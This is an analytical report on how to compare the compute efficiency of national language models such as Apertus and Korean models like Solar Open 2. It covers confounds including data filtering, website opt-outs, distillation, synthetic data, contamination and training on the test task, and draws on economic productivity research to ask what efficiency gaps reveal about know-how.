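One remedy is to give models the same questions in two languages, so that a model's result in each language depends less on which subjects the test covers. But a translated question about American law is still about American law, and translators may introduce errors or phrasing no native speaker would use. *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) notes that translation alone cannot capture the knowledge, institutions and culture of another country.

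Tests written locally avoid this, but their makers often build models too. LG AI Research, for example, compiled KMMLU-Pro and KMMLU-Redux, two of the main Korean knowledge tests. The questions come from national licensing and technical exams, but LG chose which exams to include and knows the tests better than its rivals do.

Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to label 7,340 questions from CLIcK and the two LG tests by what each required, and found that 61 per cent needed only recall of a fact or rule. A model can do well on such questions mainly because it was trained on a lot of Korean text, so a high score on them is weak evidence that its developers trained it skilfully.

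They therefore wrote harder questions that required the same knowledge as existing ones. For each original question, a language model listed the facts and rules needed to answer it, then wrote new questions that relied only on those. The model being tested has to judge whether a case meets the condition of a single rule or decide which of several competing rules applies. Of 1,964 candidates, 287 passed both automated and human checks. The table gives the percentage each model answered correctly.

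| Model | Single rule (78 questions) | Competing rules (209 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE (LG) | 50.0 | 45.5 |
| A.X K1 (SK Telecom) | 56.4 | 37.3 |
| Solar Open 1 (Upstage) | 41.0 | 28.2 |
| GLM-4.7 (Zhipu) | 64.1 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | 76.9 | 68.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 92.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 91.0 | 92.3 |

The Korean models have no home advantage on these questions. But the table overstates how far behind they are, because Kim and colleagues started from questions that at least two of the three Korean models got wrong. GPT-5.5 also generated the new questions, which may have favoured OpenAI's model. The American models are newer than the Korean ones and their compute is unpublished, so the scores cannot be converted into compute factors. "Matched" here means matched only in knowledge. All the questions are in Korean, so the study cannot show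 whether a model is better in Korean than in English.

A follow-up test is more useful for diagnosing the Korean models. When the researchers supplied the relevant facts, all three models answered at least 83 per cent of the single-rule questions correctly, so on those questions they had mostly lacked knowledge, which more Korean text might provide. The facts helped less on questions with competing rules, where a model has to work out how the rules apply. That is probably a more general ability, which English text and later training can also build.

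### Loss per byte and weighted compute

Another option is to skip exam questions and measure how well each model predicts the same passage of text. The usual loss per token is misleading for this, because a longer token is harder to predict. Dividing by the length of the tokens corrects for it:

loss per byte = loss per token / average bytes per token

Suppose two models both have a loss of 2.0 per token on a Korean text, but one averages 4.41 bytes per token and the other 3.54. Their losses per byte are 0.45 and 0.56, so the first model predicts the text better.

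Loss per byte works for comparing two models in one language but not one model across two languages, because a Korean syllable takes three bytes and an English letter only one. To compare languages, Longpre and colleagues used a loss adjusted for vocabulary and, for one of their test sets, professional translations of the same sentences. Loss per byte also requires the probabilities a model gives to each token, which are often unavailable for closed models. Even with these probabilities, a model with lower loss may not give better answers, as the seven-point gap in Foroutan and colleagues' benchmark scores suggests.

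Compute can be adjusted instead of the score. The analyst counts each token in another language as some fraction w of an English token:

useful compute = total compute × (English share + w × other share)

With w at zero, this gives the 60 per cent for Apertus. If w is 0.25, the useful share rises to 70 per cent and the largest apparent shortfall drops to 1.43. Longpre and colleagues fitted weights of this kind and also gave less credit for repeated text, which matters for languages with little text. Their formula explained 98 per cent of the variation in loss in held-out multilingual runs, compared with 70 per cent when they counted only text in the language being tested. In tests on English, French, German and Korean, *ShapleyLaw* (2026) found that the total help a language gets from the rest of the mix predicts its loss well.

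The right weight w for a particular model is hard to determine. It depends on the languages, the model's size and probably the benchmark, since a mathematics lesson in Korean may help a model in English more than a Korean novel does. Researchers have estimated weights mainly from small models, and training a second Apertus 70B in English alone to check them would be too expensive. But the exact weight matters less than the choice of benchmark. Even with the harsher interference penalty, varying w across its plausible range changes Apertus's efficiency by less than a factor of two, while switching from MMLU to INCLUDE changes it by a factor of 2.5 to 3.

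## Data quality, legal limits and borrowed capability

Language mix accounts for less than a factor of two in the Swiss model's English results, and the gaps between national models are often much larger. Several other inputs also affect scores without changing the number of operations. Some reflect skill, while others are endowments, meaning things the team already had, such as an older model or licensed books. A policy, such as a rule against using certain websites, can lower a score, and an import, meaning ability produced by another developer's compute, can raise it.

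### Filtering the web at equal compute

Most training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and much of it is spam or near-copies. To measure how much filtering helps, researchers have to keep everything else the same. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) does this by providing 240 trillion tokens of web text and fixing the training code and settings. Participants choose which text to keep, train a standard model on it and run 53 tests on the model.

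In the 416 experiments, the details of the data filter mattered a great deal. Models with 7 billion parameters, trained on 280 billion tokens, scored from 35 to 44 per cent on MMLU depending on how the filter was built. Guessing alone gives 25 per cent, so the scores corrected for guessing are about 13 and 25 per cent. On the logit scale, with the MMLU slope from the Swiss comparison, that gap equals about a 12-fold difference in compute. A nine-point gap in the middle of the scale would equal a much smaller difference. However, the slope comes from much longer training runs and may not hold for scores this low.

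*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, a 2025 study from Apple, measured the effect of data selection in compute, using more than 500 models trained with 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP. The researchers scored a sample of web documents by their similarity to practice questions from ten benchmarks, trained a small classifier to predict those scores for the rest of the web text, and kept the top tenth. To reach the same benchmark score, models trained on this selection needed 2.1 times less compute than models trained on the DataComp-LM set and 4.7 times less than models trained on unfiltered text. The older DataComp-LM filter therefore reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 2.2.

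The method favoured text that resembled the test questions, though it did not use the questions themselves, and the resulting models lost some broader ability. When the researchers aimed the filter at 39 other benchmarks, the models' scores on the original ten still matched or beat those of models trained with the older filter. Part of what developers call data quality is therefore how closely the training text resembles the test.

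Upstage ran a similar comparison for Solar Open 2. It trained a mixture-of-experts model with 10 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, once with the data recipe from its first-round model and once with the new one. To make the new recipe, Upstage cut 20 trillion tokens to 10 trillion, removed documents that repeated the meaning of others, and gave mathematics and code a share of at least 15 per cent each. The new recipe led to better results on every group of tests. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores rose by 0.216 in English programming, 0.204 in Korean mathematics and 0.146 in English mathematics.

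Such gains may not last through a full run, since the test used only about 2.5 per cent as many tokens as Solar Open 2's training. In *Advancement or Acceleration?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish data choices that improve a model's final result from those that only get it to the same result sooner. They argue that lasting gains are possible only where the training text does not match the target. Where the two already matched, five published methods for choosing the data mixture gave an average perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 19.66 to 20.17, compared with 19.71 for equal shares. Their models had at most 1.1 billion parameters. If they are right, Upstage's gains in mathematics and code are more likely to last than gains from general cleaning, because the new recipe moved the training text towards those tests.

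In DataComp-LM, Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, and it scored 64 per cent on MMLU. The smaller Swiss model, Apertus 8B, used almost seven times as much compute to train on 15 trillion tokens and scored 61.6 per cent. The DataComp-LM model was about ten times as efficient, allowing for the difference in scores.

Better filtering explains only part of this. Small models learn less and less from each extra trillion tokens, but developers often train them for longer because they are cheap to run. Meta did so with Llama 3 8B, which scored 66 per cent in the same comparison and was almost five times less efficient than the DataComp-LM model. The remaining gap between Llama and Apertus, a factor of about two, is small enough that language mix and differences in test procedure could explain most of it.

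### Whether filtering is the know-how

If an experienced team's advantage lies in choosing data, correcting for data quality would remove the skill the measure is meant to detect. Work by Li and colleagues gives this view some support. They found that human judgements of a document's quality were of little use in picking good training text, so people evidently cannot state what makes text useful to a model. Their best filter depended on which texts it was given as good examples. They chose answers from a Reddit forum and a set of chatbot instructions after testing candidates against benchmarks.

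However, the same experiments suggest that a team doesn't need expert judgment to filter data well. The best filter was a simple classifier that counts words and pairs of words. Li and colleagues published it along with 3.8 trillion tokens of filtered text, so other teams can download both without repeating the search. Testing a new filter also takes little compute. A model with 400 million parameters takes 26 hours to train on one Nvidia H100 chip, and across ten filters its scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those of a larger model that took 3,700 hours. When a 3-billion-parameter model replaced the smaller one, the correlation was 0.98.

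The Swiss team of Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested public datasets by mixing each into the last 100 billion tokens of training for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The best, a stricter version of the DataComp-LM set, raised the average English score from 45.2 to 46.2 per cent. Once a team starts from good public data, the choice of dataset seems to matter much less than the original filtering did.

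Two parts of the job are harder to copy. One is adjusting the filter to the size of the model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* puts the best share of text to keep at 3 per cent for a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP and 30 per cent for one of 10²³ FLOP, though the second figure is a projection beyond the largest models in the study. The Swiss team behind Apertus instead tightened its filter towards the end of training, from the best third of its multilingual web text to the best tenth, and it had tested its data mixtures only on models with up to 8 billion parameters. A filter that suited the 8B model may have been too strict for the 70B one. This is only a guess, because the percentages refer to different filters and collections of text, but it would help explain why the larger model gained so little late in training.

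The other is filtering text in languages with little public data. The Swiss team filtered for quality in only 20 languages besides English, because the rest had too little text to discard any. A Korean team has fewer ready-made datasets to download than an English-speaking team, so it has to make more of these choices itself.

By 2025, the methods for filtering English web text were largely codified. A team that filtered it badly may have been inexperienced, or may have started before the good datasets came out. A team's data choices for its home language are better evidence of skill, because it had less to copy there.

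### What website opt-outs cost

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to list which crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, they want to keep out. Developers who respect these files usually check them only when they copy a page. Training sets may therefore still contain ten years of articles from a newspaper that blocked AI crawlers in 2024.

The Swiss team applied the opt-outs retroactively. It ranked websites by how much text they supplied, took the top million English and top million non-English sites, and downloaded each site's robots.txt file as it stood in January 2025. If a site blocked any of a list of AI crawlers, the team deleted all its pages from the 2013 to 2024 archives. It kept pages from sites whose robots.txt file it could not find. This removed about 8 per cent of the English tokens and 4 per cent of the multilingual ones. The team still had enough text for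 15 trillion tokens of training, so the rule changed which text was used without reducing the amount of training.

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured how much such a rule lowers performance, which they call the data compliance gap. They trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one with the blocked sites and one without. Across ten general tests, the model without them averaged 42.8 per cent and the other 42.5. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well gave an average of 42.6. One reason the scores differed so little is that other sites republish much of the same material. Removing the blocked sites reduced the share of documents containing a long passage from the New York Times site only from 0.35 to 0.27 per cent.

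Excluding blocked sites reduced performance more in medicine, where major publishers have opted out. The researchers took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without the blocked sites and trained it on another 100 billion, once with the blocked medical pages and once without. Adding those pages raised the score on one medical test from 61.4 to 63.0 per cent and on a set of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. The same pages made almost no difference in a model trained on only 100 billion tokens in total, so the loss from excluding them may grow with more training.

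A result near zero from such small models doesn't rule out that compliance made Apertus 70B less compute-efficient, and Fan and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for larger models. Both models scored 32 per cent on MMLU, not far above guessing. After the correction for guessing, raising that score to 33 per cent would take about 1.6 times as much compute, if the slope from the Swiss comparison applies to scores this low. A small difference between their scores could therefore hide a real loss of efficiency. Their scores on one of the other tests differed by five points, apparently by chance. All seven researchers also worked on Apertus, so they had an interest in showing that compliance does little harm to performance.

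Their experiment also covers only one kind of legal limit. Hernández-Cano and colleagues note allegations that many open-weight models were trained on large amounts of illegal material. If competitors used pirated books, the Swiss team gave up more data than Apertus's opt-out filter removed, and comparing two versions of a web dataset cannot measure the effect of that additional loss. The team also used only permissively licensed code and removed the 5 per cent of web documents that scored highest for toxicity in each of nine languages, although it exempted some datasets.

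All of these policies can lower a model's performance without the team being any less skilled, so an analyst should add the loss back before judging the team. For opt-outs alone, the best available estimate of this loss on general tests is close to zero.

### Counting the teacher

In ordinary training, a model learns only which token came next. In distillation, it also learns the probability that a stronger model assigned to each alternative, so it gets more information from the same text.

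Panferov and colleagues used Apertus 8B as the teacher for three smaller models, called Apertus v1.1. They ran the teacher once over 1.7 trillion tokens, the best-filtered part of the Swiss data, and saved its 256 most likely next tokens at every position, which filled about 1.5 petabytes of storage. The students then trained on a weighted sum:

loss = 0.9 × distance from the teacher's probabilities + 0.1 × ordinary prediction error

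The largest student, with 4 billion parameters, averaged 61.5 per cent on six tests. Hugging Face's slightly smaller SmolLM3, trained on 11 trillion tokens, averaged 60.9. Two of the tests were multilingual, which favours the Swiss student. On the other four, SmolLM3 led by 66.8 to 65.1.

Whether the student or SmolLM3 is more efficient depends on how much of the teacher's compute the analyst includes. The student's own training took a fifth as much compute as SmolLM3's. Adding the compute used to run the teacher over the text brings this to about a third. Adding the compute used to train the teacher brings the total to four times SmolLM3's.

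Alibaba's Qwen3 4B averaged 62.1 per cent. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it did the smallest Qwen3 model, training took about 4 × 10²³ FLOP after the same halving as the Apertus v1.1 figures. That is 20 times the student's compute, but about the same as the student's and teacher's combined.

Which compute to count depends on the purpose. A government that already has an 8-billion-parameter model and wants a smaller one should count only the extra compute. Distillation takes little of it: training all three students and running the teacher over the text together took less than 12 per cent of the compute used to train the teacher. A measure of how well a team turns compute into ability has to include the teacher's training as well, though it is reasonable to divide that compute among all the models that used the teacher.

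The Swiss teacher came from the same project, so its compute at least appears in the national total. If the teacher is foreign, part of the student's ability is imported. Analysts can rarely correct for this, because the leading companies seldom publish their training compute. It is also unclear how much distillation contributed here, since the students had unusually good data too. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on the same 1.7 trillion tokens without a teacher would separate the two effects.

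### Who wrote the synthetic text

Synthetic text can pass on ability in a similar way, but it is harder to trace. Models wrote about 6 trillion of the 10 trillion tokens that Upstage used in the main stage of training Solar Open 2. Upstage doesn't name those models in its account of the pre-training mixture. For post-training, it says only that "capable agent models" produced the worked examples of office tasks.

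Generating the synthetic text could have taken considerable compute. A model of Solar Open 2's size, with 15 billion active parameters, would have used 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP to generate all 6 trillion synthetic tokens, at two operations per active parameter per token. That is 17 per cent of the compute for Solar Open 2's pre-training. A model like DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters, would have used 41 per cent. DeepSeek-V3's training took about three times as much compute as Solar Open 2's. These figures are illustrative, since some of the synthetic text may have come from public datasets that other developers had already produced.

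How much ability synthetic text passes on depends on what the model that generated it contributed. A model that rewrites an encyclopedia article in simpler words adds little knowledge, because the facts were already in the article, whereas one that solves a mathematics problem step by step supplies the reasoning itself. The percentage of synthetic text includes both kinds, so a figure of 60 per cent does not mean that Upstage borrowed 60 per cent of its model's ability.

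Even the fully open Swiss model depended on outside models to some extent. For part of its code data, the Swiss team used Alibaba's Qwen to grade samples for quality and usefulness in teaching, then trained a small classifier on those grades to rate the rest. The team also used a public set of synthetic instructions in the last stage. This took very little compute, but the judgement about which code was good came partly from Alibaba's training.

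Using synthetic text still takes some skill. Upstage had to decide what to request from the models that generated the text, discard bad answers and find the right proportion of synthetic text to use. Other Korean teams could use many of the same open models, so this borrowed capability is a bigger problem when comparing Solar Open 2 with a model whose developer wrote its own data than when comparing it with its Korean rivals. A list of the generating models, with the number of tokens from each, would allow a rough correction.

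### Weights carried over from an older model

Upstage also started Solar Open 2 with 5.69 billion parameters copied from its first-round model, about 2.3 per cent of the new model's total. They came from parts that had the same shape in both designs, including the token vocabulary, the output layer and much of the attention step. Nearly all the experts, which hold most of the parameters, started from random values.

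In a test of the benefit, a 200-billion-parameter version trained with the copied weights reached a prediction error of 1.8 after 12.6 billion tokens. The same version trained without them needed 21.5 billion, or 1.7 times as many. Earlier in training, at an error of 2.6, the ratio was only 1.15.

The test covered less than 0.2 per cent of the full run, and the copied weights had saved 8.9 billion tokens by that point. If the saving stayed the same in tokens, it would be under a tenth of a per cent of the roughly 12 trillion tokens in the full run. If the ratio of 1.7 lasted to the end, it would be nearly half the size of the 3.6-fold gap between Solar Open 2 and the more efficient Motif 3. Correcting for it would widen that gap, because Upstage's other methods would be even less efficient than they looked.

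The older model's compute sets an upper limit on the correction. Adding all of its 1.42 × 10²⁴ FLOP to Solar Open 2's 1.07 × 10²⁴ would make the new model look 2.3 times less efficient. That is too large a correction for a transfer of 2.3 per cent of the weights, though it would be fairer for LG, which kept its whole older model and enlarged it. In both cases the weights come from the team's own past work, so a new team would not have them however skilled it was.

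### Leaked questions and practice for the test

A model may do well on a test because its training data included the questions. This problem, called contamination, often happens by accident when test questions appear on web pages. The usual remedy is to search the training data for test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks to find identical passages, near-copies and tasks that meant the same thing in different words. For programming tests, Upstage went further and excluded every code project that a test had drawn on, not just the test items. Outsiders can repeat such checks on Apertus because its data are public, but not on most other models.

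Even after leaked questions are removed, models are hard to compare if developers have prepared them for the kind of question in a test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call any such preparation "training on the test task" and don't consider it cheating. A developer might include multiple-choice exercises in the training text, or choose the data mixture by its effect on benchmark scores.

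They tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and fitted:

score = chance + slope × max(0, log compute − threshold) + advantage of newer models + error

With the same compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training before each test, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant.

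Two further experiments support their explanation. When they gave the extra training only to the older models, those models scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 higher on GSM8K than the same models without it, an advantage similar to that of the newer models. The second experiment changed the usual MMLU format, in which the model sees four lettered options and picks a letter. When they instead measured which answer the model rated the most probable continuation of the question, the newer models' lead on MMLU fell to less than a point. The newer models were mostly better at answering multiple-choice questions and did not necessarily have more knowledge. Memorised test questions are a less likely explanation, since changing the format would not have removed the memorised answers.

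Seven points is a large error for a measure of efficiency, because raising an MMLU score from 58 to 65 per cent is equivalent to using about 3.2 times as much compute at the slope from the Swiss comparison. Before the extra training, Qwen 1.5 looked far more efficient than Llama 2 and the older Pythia family, but afterwards all three were about equal.

This probably doesn't explain why Apertus 70B trailed Llama on MMLU. The Swiss team put about 3 billion tokens of instructions and exercises into the final stage, a tiny share of the 15 trillion total but far more than the 30 million tokens of multiple-choice questions in the equalising experiment. Apertus 8B had the same exercises and nearly matched the Llama model of its size. The explanation would be easy to check, because giving a 70-billion-parameter model three passes through those 30 million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than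 a hundred-thousandth of the compute for Apertus 70B.

An analyst who equalises models in this way also has to change the correction for release date. In the experiment, equalising removed much of the apparent progress between older and newer models, so also subtracting the usual rate of algorithmic progress would penalise a late national model twice.

A weakness of the method is that its result depends on the choice of extra training. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets in turn. Its score on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They propose training each model on the test questions themselves, without the answers. The model first learns the format from a single solved example. It then answers each question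 many times and is rewarded for answers that match its most common one. With this training, changing the solved example moved the score by less than a point.

They applied it to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for mathematics and several versions that other developers had tuned for reasoning. The tuned versions had led the base model by 27 points on average, and nearly all of that lead disappeared. The exception was a version that DeepSeek had distilled from its much stronger R1 model, which stayed ahead. An analyst can easily equalise practice with a test format, but ability gained from a strong teacher remains, so the analyst has to count the teacher's compute.

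### Why base models are the safer comparison

Finished chat models add two more complications. Post-training can greatly raise their scores on mathematics and programming with little compute. They also use compute while answering, which training compute doesn't include. A model with 15 billion active parameters uses about 1.5 × 10¹³ FLOP to read a 500-token question and reply with one letter, and about 20 times as much if it first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning.

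*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports measurements of models that read images as well as text. Qwen3.5-4B, which reasons at length by default, used 35 times as much compute per correct answer as a model of the same size trained on carefully chosen data, though their accuracy differed by only about one point. A table of training compute and accuracy would not show this difference in the compute used to produce answers. Cutting Qwen's reasoning short would probably have lowered its score on the harder tests.

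Base models avoid most of this because they have not been through post-training and usually give short answers. An analyst comparing pre-training skill should therefore use base-model scores where they exist, obtained with the same prompts and answer-length limit. This excludes most leading American models, which companies release only after post-training.

Comparing only base models does not guarantee equal treatment, however. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found their seven-point gap among base models, and developers increasingly mix post-training material into the end of pre-training. In the last stage, Upstage added reasoning and agent data, and the Swiss team behind Apertus added instructions. An analyst can use the public Apertus checkpoint at 13.5 trillion tokens, from before the instructions were added. That checkpoint lacks the benefit of the final stage, so the other models would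 need to be at a similar point in training.

Using base models also leaves out the skill of turning a base model into a useful assistant, which matters in practice. A team may be excellent at this but ordinary at pre-training. Wang and Heckel's results suggest that some of the apparent benefit of tuning is just practice with the test format, but a model that doesn't need such practice before people can use it is still more useful to them. Reporting the two skills separately is better than using a finished model's score to measure both.

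### The size of each distortion

The table lists the main distortions. Multiplying their sizes together would count some effects twice, because the distortions overlap. For example, synthetic text is often also practice for the test, and a good filter may work partly by selecting text that looks like exam questions.

| Confound | What it is | Direction of bias | Measured size | Correction available |
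|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Skill, but now largely codified for English | Good data makes a team look more efficient | 2.1 times over an older public filter and 4.7 times over unfiltered text | Train small models on each team's data with one fixed recipe |
| Website opt-outs | Policy | Makes a compliant team look less efficient | About zero on general tests and around 2 points in medicine, for 1.5-billion-parameter models | Train with and without the blocked pages, preferably at larger scale |
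| Distillation | Import, or the team's own earlier compute | Makes the student look more efficient | Apertus v1.1 4B took a fifth of SmolLM3's compute without the teacher and four times as much with it | Add the compute for running and training the teacher |
| Synthetic text | Import if outside models wrote it | Makes a team look more efficient | Unmeasured; writing Solar Open 2's share might take 17 to 41 per cent of its training compute | List the writers and add their compute |
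| Inherited weights | Endowment | Makes the new model look more efficient | 1.7 times fewer tokens, very early in training | Add the older model's compute as an upper limit |
| Contamination | Usually an accident | Makes a model look more efficient | No reliable figure for national models | Search the training data for test questions and paraphrases |
| Training on the test task | Partly skill, partly targeting | Makes a well-practised model look more efficient | 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K | Give every model the same practice before testing |
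| Post-training and long answers | Skill, plus compute left out of the total | Makes finished models look more efficient | 35 times the compute per correct answer in one comparison | Compare base models with the same limit on answer length |
| Language share | Policy | Makes a multilingual model look less efficient in English | At most about 1.9 times for Apertus | Test in several languages or weight the tokens |
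| Counting a multiplication and addition as one operation | Bookkeeping | Makes a model look more efficient | 2 times | Recalculate with the parameter rule |

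## From an efficiency gap to a claim about know-how

A national model may still perform worse for its compute than its contemporaries after an analyst has made every correction in that table. The part of the gap that no measured factor explains is called an efficiency residual. The analyst has observed scores and compute figures but not skill, so attributing the residual to a lack of tacit know-how requires a further argument. Economists have had the same difficulty with productivity since the 1950s.

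### What economists found in their residual

Abramovitz (1956), in *Resource and Output Trends in the United States since 1870*, compared the growth of American output with that of labour and capital. Between the decades 1869–78 and 1944–53, output per head roughly quadrupled, but labour and capital per head together rose by only about 14 per cent. Productivity, or output per unit of input, must therefore have risen by about 250 per cent. Abramovitz called this rise "some sort of measure of our ignorance" about the causes of growth.

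He also warned that some of it was input that nobody had counted. The usual capital figures omitted spending on education, training, health and research, so any output it produced looked like productivity. An analyst makes the same mistake by leaving a teacher model or a year of experiments out of a compute figure.

Later economists compared individual factories. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010), a survey of this work, reports that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity made 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as one at the 10th. In China and India the ratio was above 5. Typically, 60 to 80 per cent of a plant's advantage remained a year later, so the differences were not just luck. The spread between models from a single AI developer is 41-fold on the same percentiles, so much larger that it probably reflects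 a good deal besides skill.

Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen tried to measure one part of the residual directly. As Syverson recounts, their team telephoned managers at more than 700 firms in four countries and scored each firm on 18 practices, such as how it set targets and promoted people. The managers did not know their firms were being scored. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of management scores was associated with 3.2 to 7.5 per cent higher productivity, or 10 to 23 per cent of the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of productivity.

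*What Drives Differences in Management?* (Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues, 2017), a larger survey of 32,000 American plants, similarly found that management accounted for about a fifth of the spread in productivity, roughly as much as research and development. In Danish data that Syverson cites, adjusting for workers' education, experience and similar factors only reduced the ratio between the 90th and 10th percentiles of productivity from 3.74 to 3.36.

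Nobody seems to have scored AI training teams in this way. If skill accounted for a fifth of a tenfold shortfall on the logarithmic scale, it would make a team only 1.6 times less efficient. The true share could be much higher or lower, but the factory studies don't support attributing the whole residual to skill.

### How experience builds up and fades

The best evidence on experience comes from aircraft. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied the 250 L-1011 airliners that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. The 112th plane took about a sixth as many hours of labour as the first. After that, the hours per plane rose again, which a simple learning curve cannot explain. Production had varied between 4 and 42 planes a year, and Benkard found that the figures fitted if experience faded:

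experience this month = 0.96 × experience last month + planes built last month

At this rate, a company keeps only 61 per cent of its experience after a year without production. Doubling the stock of experience cut the labour per plane by 35 to 40 per cent. Experience carried over only partly to a shortened version of the same plane, although the two versions had about 70 per cent of their tasks in common.

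If experience in training models faded as quickly as it did in Lockheed's aircraft assembly, a team would keep 78 per cent of it after a six-month gap between runs and 38 per cent after a two-year gap. The actual rates are surely different, because aircraft assembly depends on repeated manual work and Lockheed's union rules moved workers between jobs. But if a national team's skill is tacit, long gaps and departing staff should make its next model less efficient, because tacit skill fades in a way that code and written recipes do not.

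Organisations can also keep skill when their workers change. In a car plant that Syverson studied with two colleagues, a new shift began with about the same low defect rate that the earlier shift had taken weeks to reach. The plant had presumably built what the earlier shift learned into its equipment and procedures. Much less carried over between American shipyards during the Second World War, where experience at other yards was worth only 5 to 10 per cent as much as a yard's own experience with the same design.

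A newcomer can still catch up. The essay *Against Comparative Advantage* notes that the World Bank judged in 1969 that South Korea had no comparative advantage in steel. By 1981 the Bank was calling the Korean company POSCO the world's most efficient steel producer. A shortfall in a team's first model may therefore be weak evidence of what the team can do ten years later.

### Five explanations for the same gap

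Besides tacit skill, a residual can come from secrets that someone could write down, spending on experiments, different goals or luck. Secrets are the hardest to tell apart from skill, because both let a team get more from its compute and both can move when an engineer changes jobs. They become easier to distinguish when somebody publishes the method, because a rival can use a published trick almost at once but may still fail at something that takes practice.

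Experiments complicate the inference from efficiency to know-how because a team with more compute can try more settings before its main run. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured skill separately from the amount of experimenting. They tested 24 human experts and 20 AI models on eight open-ended research tasks, with at least two experts per task. By their definition, a researcher who matches an expert's score using half the experimental compute has twice the expert's "experimental taste". A national team with a tenth of a leading laboratory's experimental compute would therefore need ten times the laboratory's taste to learn as much before the main run.

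Teams may also have different goals. Lu and colleagues, some of whom worked on SEA-LION or Apertus, list choices that governments have to make, including how many languages to cover and whether a model should specialise in a field such as law. Benchmark scores may barely reflect success at such goals.

The table shows what an analyst should expect to see if a national team's shortfall came entirely from one of the five.

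| Explanation | The team's next model | After rivals publish their methods | After the team hires experienced people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit skill | Improves, unless staff leave or the gap between runs is long | Much of the shortfall remains | The shortfall shrinks as they work together |
| Secrets | Improves only if the team discovers them | The shortfall closes quickly | The shortfall shrinks at once if the recruits know the secrets |
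| Spending on experiments | Improves if the team can afford more of them | The shortfall shrinks where published results replace experiments | Little change |
| Different goals | Similar on the same tests | Little change | Little change |
| Luck | Closer to average | No change | No change |

### Improvement between models

A team that learns by doing should improve faster than the field as a whole. For example, Meta, a leading developer, reports in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that it rebuilt its pre-training system in nine months and could then match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. Meta estimated this by training a series of small models and fitting a curve to their results.

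Maverick had come out a year earlier. If the compute needed for a fixed score falls threefold to sixfold a year, general progress accounts for all but a factor of 1.7 to 3.3 of Meta's improvement. At the catch-up rate of 16 times a year, it accounts for the whole improvement. Meta had also changed the architecture, the optimiser and the data together, so the figure does not measure how much came from greater skill.

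Comparing a team's models with each other can also mislead if the first one was unusually poor. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) used a single published procedure to train reference models as a baseline for other developers. One of these, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens of filtered English web text, outscored the European model EuroLLM-1.7B, which was trained with 13 times as much compute. The tests were in English and EuroLLM is multilingual, but this could explain the whole 13-fold gap only if English made up less than 8 per cent of EuroLLM's training text, which is implausible.

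The EuroLLM team has since built models with 9 and 22 billion parameters. Nezhurina and colleagues warn that a line drawn from the weak small model to a larger one overstates how well the team's procedure scales. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) also describes better filtering of multilingual text and a schedule that moves to higher-quality data in stages. Other developers had already published both methods, so even a real improvement could come from reading their work rather than from practice. Similar doubts apply to the progress of SK Telecom and Upstage between the two Korean rounds.

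Comparing two models from one team will rarely show whether the team has learned. By the earlier estimate of chance variation, two models from an unchanged team could differ 55-fold in efficiency. But if 20 national teams each trained two models, their average improvement would be uncertain by a factor of only about 2.5. An average gain well above 2.5-fold, after accounting for general progress, would be good evidence of learning, provided that the teams had not also received much more money for experiments.

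### Skill that moves with people

The skill of building a TEA laser moved with people, but the evidence that skill in building language models does the same is mostly anecdotal. Meta's rebuilding followed a wave of hiring from rival laboratories in 2025, and the new model came from a group under Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. Fortune (2026) reported that a separate Meta unit was building a "data engine" to improve the models. Meta brought in new people, improved its data and spent a great deal of money at the same time, so nobody outside the company can separate the effects.

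A useful study would record who worked on each training run and for how long, then follow those people to their next employers. If efficiency rose soon after experienced recruits arrived, either secrets or tacit skill could be the cause. A slower improvement that depended on working side by side would suggest tacit skill. Vietnam would be a good case to study, because Lu and colleagues describe its partnership with Mila, a Canadian AI institute, as a way to transfer knowledge and train people.

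The car plant example is a reason not to rely on hiring data alone. If a company has built its engineers' experience into software that watches for failures and restarts runs, an engineer who leaves may take little of the company's advantage with them. A national team that hires that engineer but lacks the software may gain less than it expected, even if the engineer is skilled.

### Following a written recipe

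If a newcomer follows an open recipe and matches its published result, the recipe must contain most of the know-how the task requires. Google's replication of Olmo 3 7B matched the published result, but its engineers were highly experienced and could consult the original team. A first-time team working alone would be a much better test. No such replication seems to have appeared, though teams that tried and failed might not have reported it.

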